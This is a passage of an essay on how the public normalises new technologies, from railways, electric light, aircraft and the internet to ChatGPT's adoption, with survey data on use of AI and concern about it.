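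The people who saw the lake rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, against 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures. They also thought the town had warmed more (7.3 against 6.6), although only the other group had seen temperatures. The difference remained when the researchers added a trend line to the temperature graph, so people had not simply failed to spot the trend. The difference also appeared with real records of lakes and temperatures.

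Liu and colleagues think that yes-or-no data create an illusion of sudden change. In a second experiment with 398 people, 73 percent of those who saw the lake graph said the pattern had shifted at some point, against 56 percent of those who saw the temperature graph. The researchers had generated both kinds of graph with a constant rate of change, so neither contained a shift. Participants who thought they saw one rated the impact of climate change at 7.65 on average, against 6.7 for the rest.

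To explain the illusion, they built a statistical model that looks for the year in which a series changed. It applies Bayes' rule:

P(change in year i | data) ∝ P(data | change in year i) × P(change in year i)

If every year is equally likely beforehand, only the middle term matters, which is how well the data fit one steady pattern before year i and another after it. Suppose a lake froze almost every winter in the 1940s and almost never by the 2010s. Some year in between will separate the winters when it froze from those when it didn't fairly cleanly, so that year and its neighbours get a high probability. Temperatures vary more smoothly, so much of a gradual rise can fit within the ordinary spread around an average, and the probability is spread over many years. But Liu and colleagues' model compares only possible years for a break and has no option for a steady trend, so it was bound to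 find breaks somewhere.

The paper presents this as a way to improve communication without giving up accuracy. The lake graph is accurate, and it led people to take a real trend more seriously, but partly by making them see a sudden shift that had not happened. Whether that is justified depends on what people do with the mistaken belief. Someone who thinks the lake stopped freezing around 1980 may look for a cause in that year. The gain was also less than one point on a ten-point scale, measured just after people looked at a graph of an imaginary town, and it may not last.

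### From fish and weather to machines

Unlike changes in fish stocks, most changes in technology are meant to be improvements. A baseline can rise as well as fall, as the bird study suggests, and Mark Henry, in a book about Ireland's progress, called the failure to notice slow improvement "progress attention deficit". Moore distinguished between no longer remarking on a harm and no longer suffering it, and a similar distinction should hold for benefits. A driver who no longer remarks on satellite navigation may still get home sooner because of it. But Moore and colleagues measured lasting displeasure, and their data do not show whether pleasure also lasts.

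Unlike climate change, technical change is also made on purpose, so the makers of a technology have some control over how noticeable it is. A company that has improved its product has good reason to tell its customers, which should draw their attention back to the change. But it may also prefer to make a new product look familiar, as radio manufacturers did when they put their sets into wooden cabinets. Liu and colleagues tested only climate data, but if their result carries over, people will be more impressed by news that a program can now do something it could not do last year than by a test score that has risen by a few points every month, even when the underlying progress is the same.

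Moore's moving baseline probably carries over most directly, because it requires only repeated experience. If people judge a machine against those of the last few years, they are struck by the pace of improvement, as in the arithmetic model. Generational amnesia should carry over too, since a child has no earlier machines to remember, though how much this affects her view of them is a separate question.

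Changes in technology are easier to trace than changes in fish stocks, mainly because technology has dated records. A fisher of 25 cannot see the sea as it was in 1945, but anyone can look up when a phone came out, watch film of people using it, and often buy one and switch it on. But records only help people who consult them. The public's baseline for weather moved despite excellent records, including the temperatures since 1981 that Moore and colleagues used. The losses that come with a gain may also go unrecorded. Manufacturers know when they launched satellite navigation, but nobody counted each year how many drivers could find their way without it.

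Comparing old and new versions is harder when software runs on its maker's computers, because the maker can withdraw the old version. Users can then compare the new version only with saved conversations, published test results and what they remember.

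## How did railways, electricity, aircraft and the internet become ordinary?

We have dated accounts of how people reacted to railways, electric light, aircraft and the internet, from early excitement to later boredom, but the evidence is uneven. There were no opinion polls about trains in Victorian times, so the early evidence of how people felt comes from letters, newspapers and travel writing, mostly by well-off people. Regular surveys of which household goods Americans think they need go back only to 1973.

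### Railways

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened on 15 September 1830. It used only steam locomotives, which pulled passengers at about 25 miles an hour, roughly three times the speed of a stagecoach. The actress Fanny Kemble, who rode on it before the opening, closed her eyes and enjoyed a sensation of flying. In 1837 the novelist Victor Hugo looked out of a train window and saw the flowers beside the track blur into streaks of colour. Weber State University's *Industrialized Consciousness* collects both reactions.

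Others were uneasy about the railway. According to Fyfe's *On the Opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, 1830*, a crowd threw rocks at the line's surveyors and smashed an instrument, and the surveyors came back by moonlight, using distant gunshots as a decoy. Edward Stanley, a clergyman who rode on the opening day, wrote that the locomotive was starting a new era whose final results nobody could contemplate.

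People often described the speed of the early railways as the "annihilation of space and time". The historian Schivelbusch explains in *Railroad Space and Railroad Time* that when a journey took a third of the time, it seemed to cover a third of the distance. In 1839 a writer in the *Quarterly Review* imagined England shrinking until it was hardly bigger than one immense city. When lines opened from Paris to Rouen and Orléans in 1843, the poet Heinrich Heine wrote of a "tremendous foreboding" and said he could feel the North Sea breaking against his door.

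Schivelbusch argues that trains also changed how people saw the landscape. Coach passengers moved through it and could take in what was near the road, while train passengers looked at it through glass, from a compartment that no longer seemed to belong to the same space. He called the train passengers' way of seeing "panoramic perception". Madam Mayo (2018), a travel writer's blog, describes the same effect in a car in Far West Texas, where hills, fences and a petrol station slide past without sound or smell.

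Within five years of opening, the Liverpool and Manchester Railway was carrying half a million passengers a year. By 1850 the science writer Dionysius Lardner thought it "not now unusual" for people to work in the middle of London and live fifteen or twenty miles out. Passengers made roughly 70 million journeys on British railways that year, when the population was about 21 million, though nobody counted how many people never took a train.

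In the winter of 1874–75 the poet Stéphane Mallarmé, who had been a year old when Heine wrote, described Parisians travelling south for the sun as calm, self-absorbed and paying no attention to the landscape. Most of these travellers probably could not remember France without railways, so the contrast with Heine does not show that anyone's feelings had changed. But The Smart Set's *Adventure and Pain* reports that early passengers found trains tiring and disorienting and gradually got used to them. Some people still looked out of the window. About five years before Mallarmé's remark, Paul Verlaine wrote a poem in which a whirlpool outside the carriage window swallows whole plains.

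Writers began treating the train as routine sometime between 1850 and 1875, depending on the country and the writer. People still argued about safety and about where railways should go. Wordsworth had objected to a line into the Lake District in 1844 because he thought the district's value lay in its seclusion.

### What crashes did to people's confidence

On the railway's opening day, an engine hit and killed William Huskisson, a member of parliament for Liverpool, after he left his carriage at a water stop and fell on the track. The accident dominated the newspapers, but the line opened to the public the next day and carried 6,104 paying passengers in its first week. Fyfe quotes the view that the death brought the railway to a far wider audience.

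A crash near Versailles on 8 May 1842 had a stronger effect. An axle broke, and carriages with their doors locked, as was the custom, piled up on two burning engines. More than fifty people died. In *The Versailles Accident* (1879), a chapter of his book on railway accidents, the American railway regulator Charles Francis Adams wrote that the French then used the existing lines as rarely as possible and "in fear and trembling", and that some companies building new lines took steps to use horses instead of locomotives. Adams was writing 37 years later and considered the French excitable, so he may have overstated the fear. The lines whose opening so disturbed Heine started running only a year after the crash.

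In 1879, American railways were running trains in both directions on a single track without using the telegraph to keep them apart, and Adams wanted managers who allowed this to be held criminally responsible. By then few of his readers could have found trains remarkable, but the basic rules for running them were still in dispute.

Some passengers never got over a crash. Charles Dickens survived the derailment at Staplehurst, in Kent, in June 1865 and helped the dying. Weber State University's *The Modern Accident* reproduces his letter, in which he breaks off because writing about it brought back "the shake". He went on travelling by train to give public readings, but he remained afraid. A companion on those tours recorded that he would writhe with nerves whenever an express gathered speed.

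Surgeons saw many railway passengers who had walked away from a collision with no visible injury but then developed pain, trembling and sleeplessness. They called the condition "railway spine". At first they suspected hidden damage to the spine, but many later came to think that terror was the cause. Harrington (2007), in *The Railway Accident*, describes this as a shift from "shaken spines" to "splintered minds".

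By the end of the century, train crashes were also staged as entertainment. On 15 September 1896, sixty-six years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, about 40,000 people gathered near Waco, Texas, to watch two locomotives collide. The boilers exploded, killing at least two spectators, and thousands ran towards the wreck to collect souvenirs. Staged crashes remained popular at American fairs until the 1930s.

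### The audience that did not run away

In a famous story about the shock of a new technology, the Lumière brothers showed the first cinema audience a film of a locomotive pulling into a station, in Paris in 1895, and people fled. The German film historian Loiperdinger looked for evidence of this panic and found none (*Lumière's Arrival of the Train*, 2004).

Paris police files contain no record of a panic at the Lumière brothers' screenings. Historians have written a great deal about the screenings without citing a press report of one, and the brothers' published letters do not mention one. The lack of records is significant because a stampede there would have injured people, and those injuries would have been recorded. The room was a basement of about 12 by 8 metres with 180 seats and a steep staircase to the street, and a queue for the next show usually filled the entrance.

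The film was also hard to mistake for a real train. It was silent and grey, lasted fifty seconds, and was shown on a screen less than three metres wide. The picture flickered, and the projector rattled behind the audience. The film was not on the programme at the first public screening on 28 December 1895. A newspaper first mentioned a film of that kind in January 1896, and Louis Lumière did not shoot the famous version until the summer of 1897.

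Loiperdinger thinks the legend that an approaching train on screen terrified early film audiences grew out of figures of speech that were taken literally. In 1896 the French scientist Félix Regnault wrote that the locomotive swelled "as if it were going to crush the audience". Otmar Volkmer, of the Vienna Photographic Society, used almost the same words. Maxim Gorky, then a young journalist, warned his readers of a train that would turn them into a sack of lacerated flesh, but added that it was only a train of shadows.

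Showmen helped spread the story. One New York exhibitor posted paramedics with a stretcher at the door as a publicity stunt. By 1901 the British film-maker Robert Paul had made a comedy about a countryman who runs away from a train on a screen, and others soon copied it.

One witness supports the legend. Gustav Schönwald, a projectionist in Berlin in 1896, recalled twenty years later that people had fled from their seats. His memory may be right about Berlin, or later jokes may have coloured it. Loiperdinger accepts that the film startled people who had never seen moving photographs, and that an engine growing so fast on a screen was a strange sight, but he denies that they took it for a real one. Anyone in Paris could see a real train at a station without paying a franc. By 1896 trains were ordinary enough to be a dull subject, and the film's attraction was the camera's ability to show one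 moving.

The other legend is that Bavarian doctors warned against Germany's first steam railway, which opened between Nuremberg and Fürth in the 1830s. In the usual version, a board of physicians said before the opening that the speed would cause a brain disease, even in onlookers, so the company should put a high fence along the track. The sociologist Bernward Joerges examined this story in *Expertise Lost* (1994). Nobody has produced the physicians' report, and the story seems to have reached print only decades after the line opened.

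Some critics did oppose railways on medical grounds. Harrington writes in *The Neuroses of the Railway* that critics used environmental, medical and social arguments, all of which treated the railway as unnatural. Doctors later wrote at length about the effects of vibration on engine crews and of collisions on passengers. But these doctors had actual patients and wrote when trains were already common. The legend turns their concern into a foolish prediction from when railways were new.

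Both stories make the first reaction more violent than the evidence supports, and both attribute it to people who knew less than the teller. Carolyn Marvin's *When Old Technologies Were New* (1988) describes the same habit among electrical engineers, whose journals entertained readers with anecdotes about farmers, women and foreigners who misunderstood electricity. Such stories distort comparisons with the present. Someone who believes that the Victorians ran from a film will conclude that people today are unusually calm about new machines and that the Victorians got used to theirs remarkably fast. Both conclusions depend on a panic that probably never happened. The stories also make current worries easy to dismiss, and people have used them this way in arguments over one new medium after another.

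### Electric light

On 31 March 1880, the town of Wabash, Indiana, switched on four arc lamps above its courthouse. A local report that historians often quote described men falling on their knees and a crowd dumb with amazement. The report is better evidence than a legend because it was written at the time, but the town was proud of its lamps and had reason to exaggerate their effect.

Americans saw electric light as a public spectacle long before most of them had it at home. In *Electrifying America* (1990), David Nye describes the increasingly bright displays at world's fairs, in shop windows and in theatre districts. About 8 percent of American homes had electricity in 1907, 35 percent in 1920 and 68 percent in 1930. Only about one in ten farm homes had it in 1930.

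It is hard to date when electric light became routine, but it was probably before 1929. That October, Henry Ford and the electrical industry held a national jubilee for the fiftieth anniversary of Thomas Edison's lamp, at which Edison re-enacted the lighting of the first one. By then, people no longer marveled at electric light without such a reminder. But who should own the power stations and who would pay to run wires to farms remained among the most bitter political questions of the 1930s.

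Electricity frightened people again when it killed someone in public or when it stopped. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died on the overhead wires in Manhattan in front of a lunchtime crowd, and the city began cutting down dangerous wires. In November 1965 a power failure left about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada in the dark, hundreds of thousands of them in the New York subway. Nye's *When the Lights Went Out* (2010) is about such failures. The 1965 blackout made people notice how much they depended on electricity, whereas the people of Wabash in 1880 had been amazed by the light itself.

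### Aircraft

When an aeroplane first flew over Chicago in 1910, a local minister said he had never seen such a look of wonder on the faces of a multitude. Joseph Corn quotes him in *The Winged Gospel* (1983), a history of American enthusiasm for flight in the first half of the twentieth century. Corn chose the title because people spoke about the aeroplane in nearly religious terms. They expected it to bring peace and equality, and many thought ordinary families would one day own a plane as they owned a car.

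Corn thinks this faith faded around 1950, once it was clear that family planes would not become common. Flying then became ordinary in the form of airline travel, which few enthusiasts had wanted. In the mid-1950s airlines began carrying more Americans between cities than railways did. But only about half of American adults had ever flown by the early 1970s. The wonder, or at least the writing about it, had therefore faded before most Americans had been on a plane.

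People still disagreed about how loud and fast aircraft should be. In 1971 Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner, partly because people did not want to live under its sonic boom.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made flying frightening again. American Heritage reports that air travel later recovered almost to its previous level, and that the "everyday miracle" of flight again became a normal part of most Americans' mental world. As Dickens's case suggests, people's return to flying does not show how they felt on board. Complaints about comfort have also lasted. The critic John Ruskin said that the railway turned a traveller into a living parcel, and Madam Mayo says that airlines have reduced travellers further, to cattle.

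### The internet

Writers in the 1990s made the same promises about the public internet, announcing the "death of distance" much as their predecessors had announced the annihilation of space. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the rock band the Grateful Dead, published a declaration that governments had no authority in cyberspace. Sceptics included the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who wrote in *Newsweek* in 1995 that online shopping and electronic newspapers would never replace shops and printed newspapers.

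Vincent Mosco's *The Digital Sublime* (2004) compares hopes for the internet with earlier ones for the telegraph, electricity and radio. He argues that a technology begins to have its greatest effect on society when people stop seeing it as miraculous and take it for granted. If he is right, boredom with a technology is not good evidence that its effects are over.

The loss of its capital letter is a convenient sign that the internet had become ordinary. In August 2004 the online magazine Wired News announced that it would write "internet" in lower case from then on, because it was just another medium. The share of American adults who were online rose from 46 percent in the spring of 2000 to 79 percent in 2010, according to *The Fading Glory of The Television and Telephone*, a Pew Research Center report (Taylor and Wang, 2010).

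People grew more dependent on the internet as their excitement about it faded. In 2000, 29 percent of internet users said the internet would be very hard to give up, and by 2008, 45 percent did. But in 2010 only 34 percent of adults called high-speed access a necessity, and Americans were still arguing over whether the government should guarantee it and whether providers should be allowed to favour some traffic.

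### Luxuries that became necessities and went back

Those figures on necessity come from the longest series of surveys on how people's expectations of household technology change. Interviewers read out a list of goods and ask whether each is a necessity or "a luxury you could do without". The polling firm Roper first asked the question in 1973, a group led by the *Washington Post* repeated it in 1996, and Pew began asking it in 2006.

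| Percent of American adults calling it a necessity | 1973 | 1983 | 1996 | 2006 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 90 | 91 | 93 | 91 | 88 | 86 |
| Clothes dryer | 54 | 69 | 62 | 83 | 66 | 59 |
| Home air conditioning | 26 | 38 | 51 | 70 | 54 | 55 |
| Television set | 57 | 64 | 59 | 64 | 52 | 42 |
| Microwave oven | – | – | 32 | 68 | 47 | 45 |
| Home computer | – | 4 | 26 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
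| Mobile phone | – | – | – | 49 | 49 | 47 |
| High-speed internet | – | – | – | 29 | 31 | 34 |

Taylor, Funk and Clark (2006), in *Luxury or Necessity?*, compared which products people considered necessities in 2006 with their views ten years earlier. Every significant change was towards necessity, and they concluded that inventions can create needs. The share of people who said they needed a microwave doubled in that decade, even though microwaves had been in kitchens for years.

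When the recession came, the share of people who called older appliances necessities fell faster than it had risen. In three years it dropped 21 points for the microwave, 17 for the clothes dryer and 16 for home air conditioning, while the share for newer devices held steady. Morin and Taylor (2009), in *Luxury or Necessity?*, found that the drop was about as large among people who had escaped the recession as among those it had hurt, and they attributed it partly to a general mood of thrift.

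Some of the later decline has another explanation, replacement by newer technology. A mobile phone can replace a landline, and the share of adults calling a landline a necessity fell from 68 to 62 percent between 2009 and 2010. Replacement fits television less well. Taylor and Wang point out that the average American home had 2.86 sets in 2009, more sets than people, even as fewer and fewer adults said they needed one. It also doesn't explain the decline for the clothes dryer, which nothing had replaced.

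The series has flaws because its methods changed. Roper interviewed people face to face, and the later pollsters used the telephone. Pew's 2006 sample left out people who had only a mobile phone, many of them young, and the later samples included them. Including them may exaggerate the fall in the television's rating, because television matters less to the young. It cannot explain the fall in the dryer's rating, which was about 16 points both among people under 50 and among those over 50.

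The answers also seem to measure what people think a decent life requires, which depends on their neighbours and the economy as well as on the technology itself. In 2006, 98 percent of households had a television, but 64 percent of adults called it a necessity. For cable or satellite service, the figures were 82 and 33 percent. Richer people called more things necessary. Among those with family incomes of $100,000 or more, 45 percent counted at least ten of fourteen items as necessities, compared with 15 percent of those with incomes below $30,000.

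In the arithmetic model, the baseline for a thing falls only when its level falls. But within three years many people had stopped thinking of a microwave as something they needed, even though the microwaves still worked and most people presumably still owned one.

### How long it took

| Technology | First public excitement | Clearly routine by | Use at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | 1830 | 1850 to 1875 | About three journeys a year per person in Britain (1850) |
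| Electric light | 1880 | 1929 | About two thirds of American homes |
| Aircraft | 1910 | The 1950s | Fewer than half of American adults had ever flown |
| Internet | Mid-1990s | 2004 | Between 46 and 79 percent of American adults |

Going by these dates, normalization took two to five decades for the three older technologies and about one for the internet. Reddit's users began treating ChatGPT as an everyday product in less than three years. But the shortening may partly reflect how the dates were chosen. The 1929 jubilee shows only that electric light was ordinary by then, and city dwellers had probably stopped noticing it years before. The internet would appear to have taken much longer if counted from the 1970s, when university researchers were using the network. A single remark by a poet or an editor is also weak evidence of when millions of people came to see a technology as ordinary.

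The order of events is somewhat clearer. Wonder at electric light and aircraft faded before most people had electric light at home or had flown. Habituation can explain this, because people can get used to a technology without owning or using it. Americans saw lit streets and passing planes for decades and read about them constantly. The railway fits this explanation less well, because much of what was strange about it was inside the carriage, and people had to ride to get used to that. Internet use and boredom with the internet grew together.

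In every case with good evidence, accidents and breakdowns drew attention back to the technology, though usually not for long. How strongly people reacted depended on more than the number of deaths. In July 1864 a train carrying Confederate prisoners hit a coal train on the Erie Railway, killing about 60 of the soldiers on the spot, more than died at Versailles. Adams records that it "excited at the time hardly any notice", because the country was fighting a civil war.

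## How quickly did ChatGPT become ordinary?

The wonder and fear of the first railway passengers are recorded in a few letters and newspaper reports. ChatGPT's early months are much better documented, because users wrote about it online as they tried it and pollsters had begun asking Americans about AI a year before its release. About half of American adults took up chatbots in a little over three years. Over about the same period, users' questions on the largest ChatGPT forum became more routine. But concern about AI rose sharply within eight months of the launch and has not fallen since.

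### Wonder and alarm

ChatGPT had a million users after five days. Many were struck by how fluently it wrote about almost anything, in whatever style they asked for. In the first week the security researcher Thomas Ptacek asked it for a verse, in the style of the King James Bible, on removing a peanut butter sandwich from a video recorder, and thousands of people shared the result. Other users noticed how confidently it gave wrong answers. On 5 December 2022 Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because too many looked right but were wrong.

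Schools and regulators reacted within months. New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on its networks in January 2023. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, dropped the ban and wrote that the department had overlooked what the tool could do for students and teachers. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy at the end of March, and OpenAI restored it four weeks later after making changes to satisfy the authority.

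In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed. No major laboratory paused. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

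A school board that worries about essays can adapt to ChatGPT by setting different ones. The signatories worried mainly about systems that nobody had built yet, and getting used to a chatbot does little to ease that worry.

### How many people use it

OpenAI counts the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿*, collected the figures the company has published:

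| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million |
| August 2026 | Over 1 billion |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the first of these figures at a developer conference, according to *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps* (Brady, 2023). The last comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The number of users doubled in nine months, then again in six, then again in eight. It then took about ten months to grow by another quarter, and OpenAI reached a billion later than its target of the end of 2025, which was reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026). Growth then picked up, with 200 million more users in about two months.

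These are OpenAI's own figures, and outsiders cannot check them directly, but surveys give a partial check for the United States. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 44 percent of American adults said in February 2026 that they used ChatGPT, up from 34 percent a year earlier and 18 percent in 2023. OpenAI's count more than doubled over that last year, much faster than the American share grew. Most of the new weekly users must therefore have lived elsewhere or have tried ChatGPT before and started using it more often.

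In February 2026, 49 percent of American adults used ChatGPT or another chatbot, most commonly to search for information. Twenty-four percent of adults used one daily, including 4 percent who said they did so almost constantly. Chatbots were therefore routine for a large minority, but most adults still used them occasionally or not at all.

In November 2026, Kantrowitz interviewed Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, for *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's*. Fry said that ChatGPT once had no up-to-date information and would answer that a question was past its training date. "It's hard to remember this," he said, though by his account OpenAI had begun working on search only about a year and a half earlier. If Fry finds the product's earlier state hard to remember, its users probably do too.

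### What people posted about

User counts do not show whether people still find ChatGPT remarkable. The best evidence on that is the study of the subreddit r/ChatGPT by Dai and colleagues.

Dai and colleagues dropped deleted posts, moderators' posts, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments, which left posts by 89,346 people. Software converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network learned 128 recurring features, such as "requests for help", and described each post using four of them. A language model put the features into words and checked the posts against them three times each, and the majority answer was used. The researchers then removed features that were too general or too rare, or that concerned images or product launches, leaving 86.

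For each feature they plotted the share of posts that had it, averaged over 30 days. They looked for steady rises or falls over the whole period, and for changes of direction at the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases. They left December 2022 out of the trend lines, so the lines begin after the month when people were probably most amazed.

Familiarity shows most clearly in the 5,568 posts that asked for help. The share of these that asked how to use ChatGPT or wanted guidance fell from 61 percent in January 2023 to 26 percent in November 2025, while the share saying that it was not working as expected rose from 17 to 32 percent. Dai and colleagues infer that users' expectations had become more definite. Reporting a fault requires a clearer idea of how the program should work than asking what it can do.

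The program might also have failed more often in 2025, and the study cannot rule that out. But other changes also suggest that people had grown used to ChatGPT. Early users often compared it with a Google search, and later ones seldom did. Posts about logging in declined, while posts about organizing old conversations increased. People asked less about how the program represents knowledge. About half of each day's posts came from people who had not posted there before, so these changes don't only reflect early enthusiasts becoming experts. Newcomers in 2025 had probably learned what a chatbot does before they first posted.

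The early alarm on the forum seems to have faded roughly between September 2023 and April 2024. Dai and colleagues ran a version of their method that learned a new set of features whenever the old set no longer described the posts well. The set from September 2023 included a feature for controversy, danger or bans, but the set from April 2024 did not. People may still have posted about bans, but the subject no longer helped much to distinguish one post from another.

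### Therapy and companionship

Emotional uses of ChatGPT followed a different course. Posts about therapy and emotional attachment had appeared by March 2023 and rose after the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Mostly different people wrote about the two topics, and of 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, only 364 were about both. The therapy posts used words like "trauma" and "anxiety", and a fifth of them told a story of how ChatGPT had helped. The companionship posts used words like "personality" and "friend" and were more likely to give ChatGPT a name or discuss whether it was conscious.

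Among posts about ChatGPT's positive effects, the share about mental health rose from 14 percent before GPT-4o to 41 percent after it. The share about productivity stayed at 23 percent.

Dai and colleagues allowed the trend lines to bend only at release dates, so a rise that began some weeks before or after 13 May could still appear to begin on that day. OpenAI had also given ChatGPT a memory of past conversations in April 2024, which might have encouraged attachment. Dai and colleagues do not claim to have shown that GPT-4o was the cause.

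Dai and colleagues got their October 2024 alert by replaying the old posts in order and testing whether posts about therapy had become more than 5 percent more frequent than before. The alert was for therapy, not attachment, and it depended on a good description of the subject. When they used the features learned from ChatGPT's first sixteen weeks, the test never raised an alert. Someone also has to choose what to watch. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, but Dai and colleagues admit it is unclear whether anyone would have thought gratitude worth monitoring.

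How common these emotional uses are depends on whether one counts messages or people. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified a sample of conversations for *How People Use ChatGPT*, and Dai and colleagues quote their finding that only 1.9 percent of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. But in the Pew Research Center survey, 10 percent of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4 percent for companionship. These figures are compatible, because people who sometimes turn to a chatbot for emotional support may send it far more messages about other things, such as recipes and spreadsheets.

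The forum is a poor sample of ChatGPT's users, and not only because Reddit's membership is skewed. Most people in the data posted once in three years, and daily posts did not multiply as the forum's subscribers did. Some users moved to specialist forums, so a subject could decline on r/ChatGPT while people discussed it as much as ever elsewhere. The study also relied on OpenAI's own models for part of the sorting. It is therefore good evidence of the order in which subjects came and went, but much weaker evidence of how many people felt a certain way.

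### Concern that did not wear off

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows their answers, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), beside the share who had used ChatGPT.

| Percent of American adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
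|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have used ChatGPT | – | – | 18 | 23 | 34 | 44 |
| More concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| More excited than concerned | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 38 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in the third week of December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. By the first week of August 2023, the share had risen to 52 percent. ChatGPT's first rush of users, the school bans and both open letters came between those two surveys, so the polls cannot separate their effects.

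After that the figure barely moved for three years, while the share of Americans using ChatGPT more than doubled. The margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points, so the changes between 50 and 52 percent mean little. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but the jump came later. Concern kept growing among adults under 30, though the total stayed flat.

If getting used to a technology calmed people, concern about AI should have fallen as use spread. Users may be calm while non-users worry, but the figures on excitement limit how much this can explain. In February 2026, 24 percent of adults used a chatbot daily, and in June only 9 percent were more excited than concerned about AI. Even if all of that 9 percent were daily users, about three in five daily users would still not be more excited than concerned. Adults under 50 are also twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet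 they are about as concerned.

People's pessimism about AI does not come from their own experience of chatbots. In the February survey, 30 percent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 percent said they hurt it. But 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, and only 16 percent expected a positive one. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from the autumn of 2026, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found a similar split: 57 percent said AI was bad for society, while 50 percent said it was good for them personally. A person can find ChatGPT useful at work every day and still think the country would be better off if AI spread more slowly.

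Pew's results may have stayed steady partly because of the question's wording. The question is about the *increased* use of AI, so a person answering in 2026 is probably thinking of recent changes, not everything since 2021. A flat line at 52 percent could therefore mean that people have settled on an opinion or, as in the arithmetic model of a moving baseline, that they get used to old causes for concern about as fast as new ones appear. We can't tell which from Pew's data.

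Concern may also have started rising again after Pew's last survey, in June 2026. YouGov titled its report on a poll from 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent told the polling centre AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, compared with 63 percent in Pew's February survey. This comparison is loose because different pollsters ask different questions, though it doesn't look like a surge. The fears the open letters raised are clearly still widespread. Shortly before, 73 percent had told the Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

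### Outside the United States

Chatterji and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and that use was growing faster in lower-income countries. Dai and colleagues found that emotional engagement also grew over time in conversations donated to researchers by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

Americans seem to be unusually worried about AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025, the median share of people who were more concerned than excited was 34 percent. The share was 50 percent in the United States, one of the highest figures, and 16 percent in South Korea. Because this was a single survey, it does not show whether concern elsewhere jumped in 2023 and then leveled off, as it did in the United States, or rose slowly.

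### Was it a record?

News reports have often treated ChatGPT's growth as unprecedented. According to a November 2023 report on the website techyes, it had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, whereas Facebook took about four and a half years and Instagram a little over two. Threads, a social network that Facebook's owner, Meta, linked to Instagram, broke ChatGPT's record in July 2023. It reached 100 million in less than a week because Instagram's users could join with their existing accounts.

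The comparison with Facebook at a billion users is also shaky. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) says Facebook took six years to get there, and The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* says eight and a half. The longer figure is right, since Facebook opened in February 2004 and announced its billionth user in October 2012. But fewer than a billion people were online when Facebook started, so it could not have grown like ChatGPT. By 2012 about 2.4 billion people were online, and roughly two in five of them used Facebook. About six billion are online now, and ChatGPT's first billion weekly users were about one in six of them. These shares understate ChatGPT's reach a little, because Facebook counted monthly users, but they suggest that much of ChatGPT's speed came from the number of people already online.

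The same applies to the comparison with the internet. Nearly half of American adults were online by the spring of 2000, some five years after the web became a commercial medium, and most of them had to buy a computer and a connection first. ChatGPT reached 44 percent in a little over three years, with a free product that ran on devices people already owned. It did spread quickly, but it was a service added to a finished network, so comparing it with building railways exaggerates how much faster people have become at accepting new things.

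Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, calls the pattern of adoption so far "totally normal, and boring even" in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk whose title plays on the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. He draws on decades of sociological research on how people take up new tools. In his account, hype prompts people to experiment, early adopters show others what is possible, and the others then try the tool themselves. Most people wait until its usefulness is obvious. They trust their own experience over the hype and abandon tools that disappoint them.

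This claim is about the way people adopt technologies, so fast adoption does not refute it. The evidence fits it reasonably well. Half of American adults were still not using chatbots more than three years after ChatGPT's launch. Posts on r/ChatGPT shifted from requests for guidance to complaints about faults, which looks much like the learning Vinsel describes. His argument explains less about people's feelings. It explains why people keep a tool they find useful, but not why they would go on using it while believing it is bad for society.

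*Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), a talk on AI in education, also criticizes the word "normal" and treats calling AI normal as a rhetorical act. Bear and Knobe's findings give some support to this criticism. They suggest that people use "normal" to mean both what is common and what is ideal, and Vinsel's evidence concerns only what is common.

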